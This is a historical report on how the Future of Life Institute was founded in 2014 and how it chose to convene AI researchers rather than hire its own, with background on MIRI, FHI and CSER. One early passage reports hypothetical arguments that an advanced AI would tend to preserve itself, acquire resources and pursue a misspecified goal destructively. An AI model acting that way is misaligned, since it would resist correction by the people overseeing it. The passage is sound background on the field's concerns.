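# The Future of Life Institute, 2014–2017: Founding and Early Strategy

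## Organisations working on existential risk before 2014

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation, in the Boston area in spring 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field was small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, had existed since 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford since 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, in England, had famous advisers but no research programme yet. FLI took much of its form in response to what these three organisations did and what they left undone.

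### Existential risk and AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central concept, existential risk, in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In their history of the subject, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date its study as a unified field from that paper. Earlier scientists had mostly worried about one threat at a time, such as nuclear winter, whereas Bostrom grouped threats by what humanity stood to lose. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived it, unlike a war that killed millions but left humanity's long-term future intact.

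The case for giving such risks priority rests largely on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of lives. Bostrom (2012) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, because so many future lives depend on it. In an earlier estimate, which Beard and Torres recount, he supposed that the supercluster of galaxies around our own holds 10^13 stars and that an average star could sustain 10^10 people, which makes room for 10^23 people per century. If humanity would otherwise fill that space, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10^17 lives per century in expectation. This calculation counts a person who never comes to exist as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected that assumption, holding that utilitarians want to make people happy but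 are "neutral about making happy people". Even on his view, the deaths of everyone now alive would count, so there is still a case for giving these risks priority, but it rests on far smaller numbers.

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and in line with what people intend. MIRI called its own version of this work "Friendly AI".

The worry behind the research is that designers will give an AI system a goal that leaves out most of what they care about, and that a capable enough system, without being hostile, may reach the goal by means that destroy the rest. In 2002 Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself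 and acquire resources, which suggests that people might find such a mistake hard to correct. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", which might also leave people little time to respond. In 2013 these concerns rested on argument and thought experiment, since no existing system came near the abilities they assumed.

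### MIRI, FHI and CSER

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. (Beard and Torres wrongly date the founding to 2005.) It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013, and its first stated purpose was to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself. From about 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, chiefly a conference called the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's long series of online essays on reasoning. In early 2013 MIRI decided that it had done enough outreach and turned to mathematical research, according to the research part of its *2013 in Review*, written by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. At the end of that year it had five full-time staff, four who ran operations and Yudkowsky, the only researcher.

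MIRI had a good income for such a small staff. The fundraising section of its *2013 in Review* (2014) lists gifts totalling about $1.66 million for the twelve months from March 2013. Nearly a third of that was a single donation of cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, and the investor Peter Thiel gave another $250,000. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports contributions of $1,237,557 for the calendar year 2014.

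Bostrom directed FHI, an academic institute within Oxford's philosophy faculty. In 2005, James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, a small portion of which paid for a few people at FHI for three years (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). According to Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI had three researchers besides the director in its early days. They worked at first on the ethics of human enhancement, with a European Union grant. AI became a main subject only around 2011, when FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

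By the spring of 2014 FHI had grown to twelve staff, nine of them researchers, on a budget of about £700,000 a year. These figures come from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014), the notes of an interview with the manager who ran much of FHI's daily business. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh still acknowledged that more than 80 per cent of the money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, both of which would end within two years.

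CSER was the newest of the three and was still being set up. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed it in November 2012. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a progress report from the following summer. By then a humanities centre at Cambridge had agreed to host it, and Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church had joined its advisory board. The founders had also applied with FHI for a five-year grant from the European Research Council, but the bid failed after passing two rounds. Beckstead found that in April 2014 all three founders still had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh was raising his own time on CSER from 30 to 80 per cent, and the centre had not started a research programme, although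 its founders were already giving lectures and consulting policymakers.

Tallinn was the most visible link between these organisations. Timelines names him and Thiel as the key funders of the field in its early years. He gave MIRI $100,000 in the year from March 2013, about 6 per cent of its income. CSER depended on him far more heavily. His £60,000 was its seed money and paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, the website and the first workshops. The one large philanthropic gift to FHI that Beckstead recorded came from Alexander Tamas, who paid for Dewey's fellowship.

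A wider pool of donors was forming in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape after 2009, when Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and the graduate student William MacAskill set up a charity whose members give a tenth of their earnings to causes they judge effective. The movement first focused on global poverty, but in July 2013 Muehlhauser listed the long-term future, including AI, among its four main areas.

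Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, a few months after FLI's founding. Bostrom began it in 2009 as a general book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The book explains why a machine far more capable than people could be disastrous and hard to control. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly.

### What was missing

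Few working AI researchers took part in any of this. The best evidence comes from MIRI, which was trying to recruit them. Its five research workshops in 2013 were attended by 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and only four in computer science, and three of the 35 were assistant professors or above. MIRI described the participants as almost all under 30, with few publications. Muehlhauser also reported that the leading researchers he wanted as collaborators most often complained that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth following.

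The separation between AI researchers and groups working on existential risk was less complete than later accounts can suggest. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the discipline's main scientific society in the United States, ran a presidential panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members, all established researchers, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control, but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook mentioned Friendly AI for the first time and cited Yudkowsky. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in January 2011, and Russell gave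 the keynote address at another Oxford conference in September 2013, as Sandberg records. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it also set up an AI ethics board.

Some prominent people in AI had already engaged with the question, a few of them publicly, but these contacts were scattered, and philosophers had laid the groundwork for the Oxford meetings. The AAAI panel was the only time the profession itself took up the subject, and the panel's doubts gave its members little reason to develop it into a research field.

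The subject's reputation was a further obstacle. "It tends to be regarded as a flakey concern," Price told the Associated Press when he announced CSER (Hui 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). He wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he argued that the reputation was itself dangerous, because if the risks were real, keeping them outside serious investigation for sociological reasons made matters worse. The reputation came partly from the field's origins, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both come out of transhumanism, the movement for radically enhancing human beings by technology, and much of the early discussion took place on blogs.

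MIRI's donors show how narrow the field was. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and about 35 replied. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on two online forums, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four more through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI concluded that it had great difficulty winning donors who had not already had long exposure to these ideas. More than 450 volunteers had signed up on its website, but together they contributed only about 25 hours a month, according to the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013).

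Muehlhauser thought the isolation was avoidable. He wrote that he had found earlier related work in ordinary academic fields for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and that researchers could often state the problems without mentioning Friendly AI. But he added that people who worked on such a problem only for its mathematical interest tended to drift towards versions that were no use for safety. If he was right on both points, mainstream researchers could do much of the work, but somebody would first have to persuade them that its purpose was worthwhile.

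Money for this work was hard to find. In the year from March 2013, MIRI received nothing from grantmakers except free advertising from Google, and it had only begun to apply late in 2013. In November 2012, FHI was paying two researchers from its unassigned funds until it could secure grants for them, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The Oxford Martin School's direct funding of FHI also ended in 2012, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. None of the three organisations ran a grant programme open to AI researchers at other universities. The closest equivalent was a couple of FHI prizes, worth a few thousand pounds each, for students who wrote dissertation abstracts on topics that interested the institute.

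MIRI regarded technical research on AI safety as its core mission and had raised over a million dollars in a year before Musk made the donation that Ough calls the first major funding for such work. There was not yet any money for people outside the small circle of institutes.

The last gap was geographical, since MIRI worked from downtown Berkeley and the other two from England, leaving the universities around Boston without a comparable organisation nearby. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett had founded another American organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in 2011. In October 2013 MIRI arranged a talk by Yudkowsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one by its research associate Paul Christiano at Harvard, but visiting lectures provided little connection to two of the strongest concentrations of scientists in the world. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction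 organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported on 31 May 2014 that Tallinn, one of the five founding members of a new institute there, had just spoken at its launch.

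## How five founders set up the institute in 2014

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, spent January 2014 promoting his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. One chapter discusses his worry, which he had held since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, that people were gaining technological power faster than the wisdom to manage it. That New Year he had resolved not to complain about anything without seriously considering what he could do about it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recounts how he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, spent the book tour planning a nonprofit that would help people handle new technologies well. By early February they had recruited three more founders.

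### Recruiting the founders

Chita-Tegmark was a doctoral student in psychology at Boston University. She insisted on a positive name, as different as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". The name Future of Humanity Institute was already taken, so the couple settled on the Future of Life Institute, which they also thought more inclusive.

On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where the couple persuaded Anthony Aguirre over dinner to join the project. Aguirre, an old friend, was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He had run the physics foundation FQXi with Tegmark for years, so he already knew how to manage a small nonprofit.

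The following week Tegmark was in London, where Demis Hassabis invited him to DeepMind's headquarters. Google had just bought the company for about $650 million. Tegmark was struck by how much it had grown since Hassabis visited him at MIT two years earlier, and he thought its attempt to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The next evening he described the plan for the institute to Jaan Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn agreed to fund it. Tallinn was also a founder of CSER and a donor to MIRI, so he had close ties to the existing organisations.

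Tegmark wanted one more founder to lead a team of young volunteers. He chose Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to start Citadel, a shared house for young idealists near Boston. The Tegmarks invited her to their home in early February, and by Tegmark's account they had founded the institute before they finished their sushi. Krakovna is now best known as a safety researcher at DeepMind, but she did not work there in 2014. She met the company's leaders at FLI's first conference.

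Tegmark wrote this account three years later, in a book dedicated to the FLI team, and shaped it as a story. It is still the most detailed record of those weeks, and no other account contradicts its dates. It leaves out a visit to MIRI during the book tour. When Krakovna announced the institute online in June 2014, someone who had met the Tegmarks on that visit replied that Tegmark had said he was thinking of giving more of his time to existential risk, and had asked how he could help. The person no longer remembered what they had asked for, only that it was more modest than a new organisation at MIT with a stellar advisory board.

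That memory was only about five months old, and it fits the rest of the story. It suggests that Tegmark was still taking advice in January or keeping his plans to himself. It also makes MIRI an unlikely source of the idea for FLI, though MIRI welcomed the result.

### The part played by the rationality community

Most of the founders had known one another for longer than the few weeks in which Tegmark describes them coming together. The fullest evidence is a case study of FLI by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on avoiding mental biases and making better decisions. CFAR (2017) published it in a set of case studies of its own influence.

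CFAR traces the connections to 2011, when Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn worked together on an FQXi conference. Krakovna attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops that summer and moved to Boston for her doctorate in the autumn. There she joined the local rationality community, a group that met to practise clearer reasoning and had held monthly meetups linked to the forum Less Wrong since at least 2010. She had given AI safety little thought before 2011, and conversations in this group helped persuade her to take the risk more seriously.

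Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. The same year, Krakovna and several other Boston rationalists set up a house called Citadel, modelled on similar houses in California and New York. Tallinn and Max Tegmark met Krakovna when they visited Citadel that autumn. According to CFAR, Tallinn, the Tegmarks and Aguirre already wanted to do more about existential risk. Meeting people who cared intensely about the subject helped them imagine an organisation in which volunteers would contribute many of the ideas and carry them out.

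CFAR counts four of the five founders, all except Aguirre, as its alumni. It also quotes Tegmark calling CFAR "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". He explained that seeing so many talented, idealistic people had given him confidence that the founders' ambitious plans could succeed.

CFAR had a strong reason to look for such influence. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded it $1,035,000 over two years. *Center for Applied Rationality general support*, Open Philanthropy's published reasoning for the grant, lists publishing measures of CFAR's impact, especially on its alumni's plans, as one of the milestones for renewal. The case studies followed in January 2017. Open Philanthropy had already concluded that the workshops played "a significant role" in FLI's founding, but its opinion is not independent support for the claim because it was based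 on conversations with CFAR and comments by Tegmark.

CFAR plausibly helped connect Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn with Krakovna and with a group of willing volunteers. The three men did not need CFAR to introduce them to each other. The workshops also cannot have given the founders their interest in existential risk, because Tallinn had helped to propose CSER four months before he attended one, and Tegmark had worried about technology for decades.

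Even this share is hard to separate from the influence of the wider rationality community, which was active in Boston before CFAR existed. Jim Babcock, one of the rationalists who started Citadel, guessed that without CFAR the house would not have formed in 2013 and the Boston group would have been much less able to support FLI. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community as a whole, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did and the January 2015 conference might not have happened, although some of the founders would most likely have pursued some project on existential risk.

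Her version fits the evidence best. The Tegmarks started the effort and turned first to friends from physics. One founder and many of the people who did the work in 2014 came from the rationality community, and the volunteers used Citadel as their hub that year. This is consistent with Tegmark's account, in which he approached Krakovna because he wanted someone to lead volunteers.

### The first meeting and the April article

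About thirty students, professors and other people from the Boston area came to the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014 for the first brainstorming meeting. They broadly agreed that the institute should pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but that its first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Max Tegmark was already thinking a lot about AI after visiting DeepMind, and the local rationalists who supported the project had been discussing the risk for years.

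Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, suggested starting with a newspaper article that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell as co-authors. He knew Hawking as a fellow physicist but had never met Russell, although all three sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss, 2014). *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the article down. Tegmark then posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog in April, and the site's founder, Arianna Huffington, put it at the top of the front page.

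A version in *The Independent* followed on 1 May. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with the science fiction film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They described self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as only symptoms of an arms race in information technology.

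The article also compared the arrival of advanced AI to that of aliens, in a passage the blogger Wei included in a long quotation in *We should take Skynet seriously*. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. Yet the article argued that the world was responding to AI in more or less this way. The analogy supports preparing early, but it assumes that something comparable was coming, which many AI researchers doubted.

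Hawking and colleagues added that little serious research on these questions was going on outside a few small nonprofit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. FLI had barely begun to meet and had done no research, but the list placed it publicly beside organisations with years of work behind them, a month before its launch. The version in *The Independent* ended with short biographies, which described Tegmark as a physics professor and the author of *Our Mathematical Universe* but did not mention that he was a founder of FLI, one of the institutes he was recommending.

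Three of the four authors were physicists. Russell was the only AI researcher, though a very prominent one. The article shared this weakness with the earlier efforts at Oxford and Cambridge.

Tegmark credits the article with triggering a wave of media coverage that lasted for the rest of the year, as Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders joined in. The article may well have prompted some of that coverage, given Hawking's fame and the prominent placement. But *Transcendence* had already brought the subject to cinemas, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Coverage would probably have grown anyway, and there is no good way to tell how much the article added.

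### The launch at MIT

On 23 May, the five founders celebrated FLI's incorporation, again with sushi. They launched it publicly the next evening, a Saturday, in an MIT lecture hall that Tegmark remembered as packed. pgEd's *The Future of Technology* (2014), a notice from a genetics education project whose director spoke at the launch, lists a two-hour event starting at seven o'clock.

The full title was "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". Alan Alda, the actor known for the television series *M\*A\*S\*H* and for presenting science programmes, moderated a panel of five. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, gives each speaker's subject:

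| Speaker | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| George Church | Professor of genetics, Harvard Medical School | Synthetic biology |
| Ting Wu | Professor of genetics, Harvard Medical School | Personal genetics |
| Andrew McAfee | Associate director, MIT Center for Digital Business | The economic gains and inequality that digital technology may bring |
| Frank Wilczek | Professor of physics, MIT | Near-term AI and autonomous weapons |
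| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype | Long-term AI and the singularity |

Only Tallinn's subject was the long-term future of AI, even though the March meeting had made AI safety the institute's first priority. None of the five was an AI researcher. The founders were presenting FLI as an institute for powerful technologies in general, and they relied on scientists they already knew. In a notice before the event, the Future of Humanity Institute described Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as FLI board members, so four of the six people on stage already had ties to the institute. Most of the four had an advisory role.

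The panel's breadth let a general audience come for genetics or jobs and hear about AI as one technology among several, with benefits as well as dangers. According to CSER, the panel also discussed how scientists can argue for safe progress.

FLI's first mission statement was equally broad. The institute's purpose was "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop "optimistic visions of the future", including good ways for humanity to steer its own course as new technologies and challenges arose. The statement does not use the word "risk" or mention AI. Its optimism matches the tone that Chita-Tegmark had wanted for the name. FLI could also fulfil it without doing its own research, since "catalyze and support" describes helping other people's work.

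The same broad wording makes it a poor guide to what the founders meant to do first. FHI's notice more directly described the institute as dedicated to "responsible innovation and the reduction of existential risk". Krakovna's announcement also called FLI an existential risk organisation, but she was writing for readers who knew the term and mostly approved of it.

### March or May

Sources disagree about when the founders established FLI. CFAR gives March 2014, and others have repeated that date. FLI's *Our history* gives May and groups the founding with the launch at MIT. Tegmark writes that he founded the institute in the spring, but in his epilogue he treats the dinner with Krakovna in early February as its birth.

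These dates refer to different steps. CFAR does not explain why it gives March, but the most likely reason is the meeting on the 15th, when the founders first gathered a wider group and agreed on a goal. In May they celebrated the incorporation and opened the institute to the public. The exact day of the legal filing is less certain, since 23 May is the date of the celebration.

March is a reasonable founding date for the group and May for the organisation. The article by Hawking and his co-authors appeared between those dates, and its readers would have assumed that FLI already existed.

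### The first months

In June 2014 FLI had no paid staff. Krakovna described it as a US East Coast hub for people who cared about existential risk, and its main activity was still brainstorming meetings. Local scientists and rationalists met, usually at the Tegmarks' house, to discuss current and possible projects, and smaller groups met separately to work on particular ones. Participants rated the ideas, and those with the highest ratings became projects. The article with Hawking had been the first project.

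The plans Krakovna listed varied greatly in scale. One was to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk, which a few volunteers could do in their spare time. Another was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety a mainstream subject. She also invited readers to suggest projects, talks and research questions for an "idea bank", but warned that the volunteers could take up only a fraction of them.

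One reader objected that FLI seemed to be promoting the conclusions of other existential risk organisations without doing research, and said that four groups with such close connections should question one another. Krakovna asked what they might be expected to disagree about. The reader answered that intelligent people who thought about the matter for themselves were unlikely to reach exactly MIRI's conclusions, and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on important points.

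The objection had some merit. Tallinn and Tegmark both had ties to CSER, and Krakovna herself called FLI a sister organisation of the other three. If the founders wanted to make AI safety mainstream, they would have to deal with researchers outside this network, many of whom thought its fears were exaggerated.

The first press coverage concentrated on the founders and their ideas, as the institute had little else to show. *The Atlantic* interviewed Tegmark in May under the headline "But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?". In September *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American universities, interviewed Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna for an article, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. That article, Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opens with Bostrom and his thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more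 paper clips. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had just reached American bookshops, so the new institute benefited from the attention the book attracted. The *Chronicle* also brought the founders' views to the academics they hoped to reach.

Tegmark had meanwhile met Russell in person for the first time, in a Paris café in June. Russell said that progress in AI had convinced him that machines might match human abilities within the century. He was hopeful but did not think a good outcome was guaranteed, and he argued that the unanswered questions were so hard that researchers should start on them immediately. Unlike any of the five founders, Russell knew the leading people in the field.

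## The decision to convene researchers instead of hiring them

When Krakovna announced FLI online on 14 June 2014, a reader asked how it differed from MIRI, FHI and CSER. She answered that MIRI did technical research, and that FLI was "less focused on research and more on outreach" than FHI and CSER. She thought it was well placed for outreach because it had many volunteers and good academic connections. Its location also let it involve researchers from Harvard and MIT directly in its brainstorming and decisions.

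Some of FLI's early outreach was publicity, but the founders also wanted to bring AI researchers together. That made the institute a convener, an organisation that brings other people together and does not produce the research itself. Aguirre later used the word in an interview with Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety. He said FLI had tried to get academics, nonprofits, companies and a few policymakers talking "before any of them were talking to each other". This slightly overstates the case, since Hassabis and Russell had both spoken at Oxford meetings before FLI existed, but such contacts were rare.

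Krakovna, Tegmark and Aguirre have each described the early days, and none of them mentions a discussion about whether to hire researchers. They explained why they chose outreach, but their reasons for doing without a research staff mostly have to be inferred.

### The division of labour with MIRI, FHI and CSER

Krakovna supported her answer with MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published three days earlier. MIRI intended to put more effort into its mathematical research on Friendly AI and less into everything else. It would leave most public outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, Stuart Russell and others. It would also finish a few projects in "strategic research", its name for work on questions such as how AI might develop and how people could prepare, and then leave most such research to FHI, "plus CSER and FLI if they hire researchers".

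Krakovna wrote in her summary that MIRI was leaving both outreach and strategic research to the other three organisations. She left out the condition, which FLI did not meet.

MIRI had decided to cut its outreach a year before FLI existed (MIRI, 2013). It was unsure that more outreach would achieve much, and it thought that FHI and CSER had "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". By June 2014 it believed the decision had proved right, and it credited FHI, CSER and FLI with substantial success, thanks partly to their universities and impressive advisory boards. This was generous to FLI, which had launched less than three weeks earlier and whose main achievements were the article with Hawking and one panel discussion.

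MIRI had also heard that AI researchers accepted that the subject looked important and were starting to ask what they and their students could do about it. MIRI hoped to answer with its own research agenda, but it admitted that newcomers struggled to contribute at its workshops without better tutorials and more time to think. Interested researchers therefore had little they could start on, and a convener could help by collecting a wider range of problems, including some closer to their existing work.

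The four organisations compared as follows in 2014:

| Organisation | Main product | Staff | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematical research on AI safety, with 14 technical papers and reports in the year | Three full-time researchers by December, plus operations staff | Mathematicians and computer scientists who might join the work |
| FHI | Academic research, with over 20 publications and policy reports in the year | Twelve in the spring, nine of them researchers | Academics, policymakers and general readers |
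| CSER | Lectures and advice, with a research programme still to come | A part-time manager and three founders with other jobs | Academics and policymakers |
| FLI | Meetings, public events and articles | Volunteers only in June | AI researchers, other scientists and the public |

In practice the roles overlapped. In its review of the year, MIRI acknowledged that FHI had made some technical progress and that MIRI itself had done some outreach. FHI hardly needed help with publicity. It counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so FLI would have made little difference if it had only added to the press coverage. MIRI's review also listed building coalitions and pitching the field to grantmakers among the other organisations' strengths, and a newcomer had much more room to contribute in those areas.

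### What the founders had and what they gave up

Unlike Krakovna, who pointed to FLI's own strengths, Tegmark gave reasons based on the subject. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge, argued that the research problems involved both AI and society, so researchers from many fields would have to work on them together. In his later book, Tegmark added that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects they could begin at once. He hoped researchers would start on this work if they saw a consensus that it was valuable.

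A convener can only do this if busy people answer its invitations. Tegmark and Aguirre were professors at well-known universities, so AI researchers might return their calls, but as physicists they could not assure those researchers that the subject was sound. Russell could, and by June he had joined FLI's advisory board. Krakovna said the board was "not just for prestige", because its local members came to meetings and some of the others worked on projects remotely. The board also included two actors Tegmark already knew, Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. When a reader asked what Freeman was doing on a scientific advisory board, Krakovna replied that he could advise on explaining science to the public.

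Tegmark recalls phoning large numbers of AI researchers to assemble a critical mass for FLI's first conference, since those who accepted would attract the rest. This mattered a great deal because many scientists found the subject slightly embarrassing. A professor who might not want to be the only respected researcher there could safely attend as part of a group.

The institute next needed money, both to hold meetings and to pay for the research that persuaded attendees would want to do. Tallinn could help with the meetings. Tegmark says that government agencies had so far offered essentially no support for the research, and he called finding a funder "the ultimate moonshot triumph". This became realistic late that summer, when Elon Musk agreed to attend the conference and perhaps pay for a research programme.

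A convener also benefits from looking neutral. If FLI had employed researchers with their own agenda, guests might have suspected that its meetings were meant to promote it, and FLI might have competed with them for grants. No founder gave this as a reason for having no research staff. Tegmark came closest when he wrote that FLI wanted to stress common ground and help people with very different opinions get along. Aguirre's recollections are also consistent with this explanation. He told Filan that FLI's early positions on autonomous and nuclear weapons conflicted less directly with the aims of the major AI companies than did its 2023 call for a pause in AI development. He also remembered that before the heads of AI laboratories became "bitter rivals", they would sit in one room, smiling and agreeing with each other.

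FLI was fairly neutral about which research people should do, but it had already decided that the risk deserved attention. Tegmark's essay for Edge lists eight "ill-informed views" about AI that he thought were drowning out serious discussion. The first is scaremongering, but the list also includes the sceptical belief that machines will not match human abilities in our lifetime, which was a respectable opinion among AI researchers.

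The best argument against hiring was probably that there was hardly anyone to hire. MIRI began 2014 with several open problems and very few people to work on them. It added only two full-time researchers that year, and in June it believed it was the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. A new institute would have competed for the same few candidates. It could achieve much more by getting even a few dozen established AI researchers interested, each with students and a laboratory, than by employing two or three people in Boston. MIRI's experience supports this argument, but the founders left no record of making it.

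The choice had several drawbacks. Without researchers of its own, FLI had little ability to check the claims it was publicising, and it relied on Russell, MIRI and FHI's Daniel Dewey for much of the technical content. It could not take on much of the strategic research that MIRI was giving up. Its success would also depend on what attendees did after the meetings, and if they carried on as before, FLI would have achieved very little.

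### The likeness to FQXi

Tegmark and Aguirre had been running a similar organisation for physics, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), since 2005. FQXi awards grants, holds conferences and runs essay contests on the foundations of physics and cosmology. It concentrates on new ideas that are "unlikely to be supported by conventional funding sources", as Aguirre, Foster and Merali put it in *How should humanity steer the future?*, a collection of prize-winning essays. Anyone can enter the contests, and FQXi chooses up to twenty winners from well over a hundred entries, using the opinions of entrants, its members and a panel of judges.

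FQXi's first $6.2 million came from the John Templeton Foundation, whose aim of reconciling science and religion could have put physicists off. Tegmark said the money came with "no strings attached", and the physicist Sean Carroll, a critic of Templeton, was satisfied that FQXi was independent. So FQXi's two founders already had experience persuading sceptical scientists to accept money from a donor with strong views.

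The two institutes also used similar language. FQXi exists to "catalyze, support, and disseminate research", while FLI's first mission statement promised to "catalyze and support research and initiatives". The question for FQXi's 2014 contest was "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?". Sandberg (2014), in *Essay contest*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list on 10 February, at about the time FLI's founders were completing their team. The announcement said that dystopian visions of the future were common and optimistic ones rarer. Three months later, FLI's mission statement called for "optimistic visions of the future" and for humanity to steer its own course. By the time the winners were known, *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) described the contest as one FLI had run in partnership with FQXi.

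Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre has called FQXi the model for FLI in his account of how FLI began. Tegmark mentions FQXi only when describing Aguirre, and Aguirre did not bring it up with Filan. The comparison is therefore this report's own, although nine years of running FQXi must have affected how they set up FLI.

At FQXi, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists funding other physicists, and they had the money from the start. In AI they were outsiders without a grant budget, so they had to bring researchers together first and look for money as they went.

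### The objections of June 2014

One reader thought FLI should be debating the other three organisations instead of promoting their conclusions. Krakovna responded by asking what they might be expected to disagree about, but did not say in the discussion whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI.

Her reply was weak because it left out disagreements she could have mentioned. A year earlier, MIRI had questioned whether more outreach was worth much, and FLI was now making outreach its main activity. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out a second difference, that MIRI had chosen a narrow path and other organisations could pursue different research at the same time. Had FLI considered doing that?

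This time Krakovna explained that FLI was young and did not want to narrow its scope too early. It was concentrating on outreach "at the moment", but was also interested in strategic questions that might complement MIRI's technical work. Her answer shows that she did not regard the lack of research as permanent. But it does little to address the first reader's concern, because research that complements MIRI's is unlikely to test whether MIRI is right.

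FLI's next actions were a better reply than anything Krakovna wrote. It spent the rest of the year inviting AI researchers from outside the existing circle, including people who disagreed with MIRI. Tegmark wanted to get past the argument about how worried to be, so FLI did not set out to hold the debate that the first reader wanted. This was a sensible way to build a coalition, because someone who thinks advanced AI is centuries away can still support research on making systems reliable. But it also meant that a researcher's support for the work would reveal little about whether they accepted the case for existential risk.

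### How the work narrowed to AI

In its first months, FLI's interest in risks other than AI was real but not well developed. When a reader asked which organisation was best to support against risks from artificial biology, Krakovna said none came to mind, although FLI had a long list of candidates.

By the autumn of 2014, AI had become FLI's main focus. Tegmark writes that after the launch the team spent the rest of the year on the conference, which took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Of the six news items in Galef's newsletter from late November, four are about AI, one announces the essay winners, and one covers what FHI staff had learned about biosecurity at a meeting in London. This fits Tegmark's account, though a newsletter partly reflects current events, and Musk had brought AI into the news that autumn.

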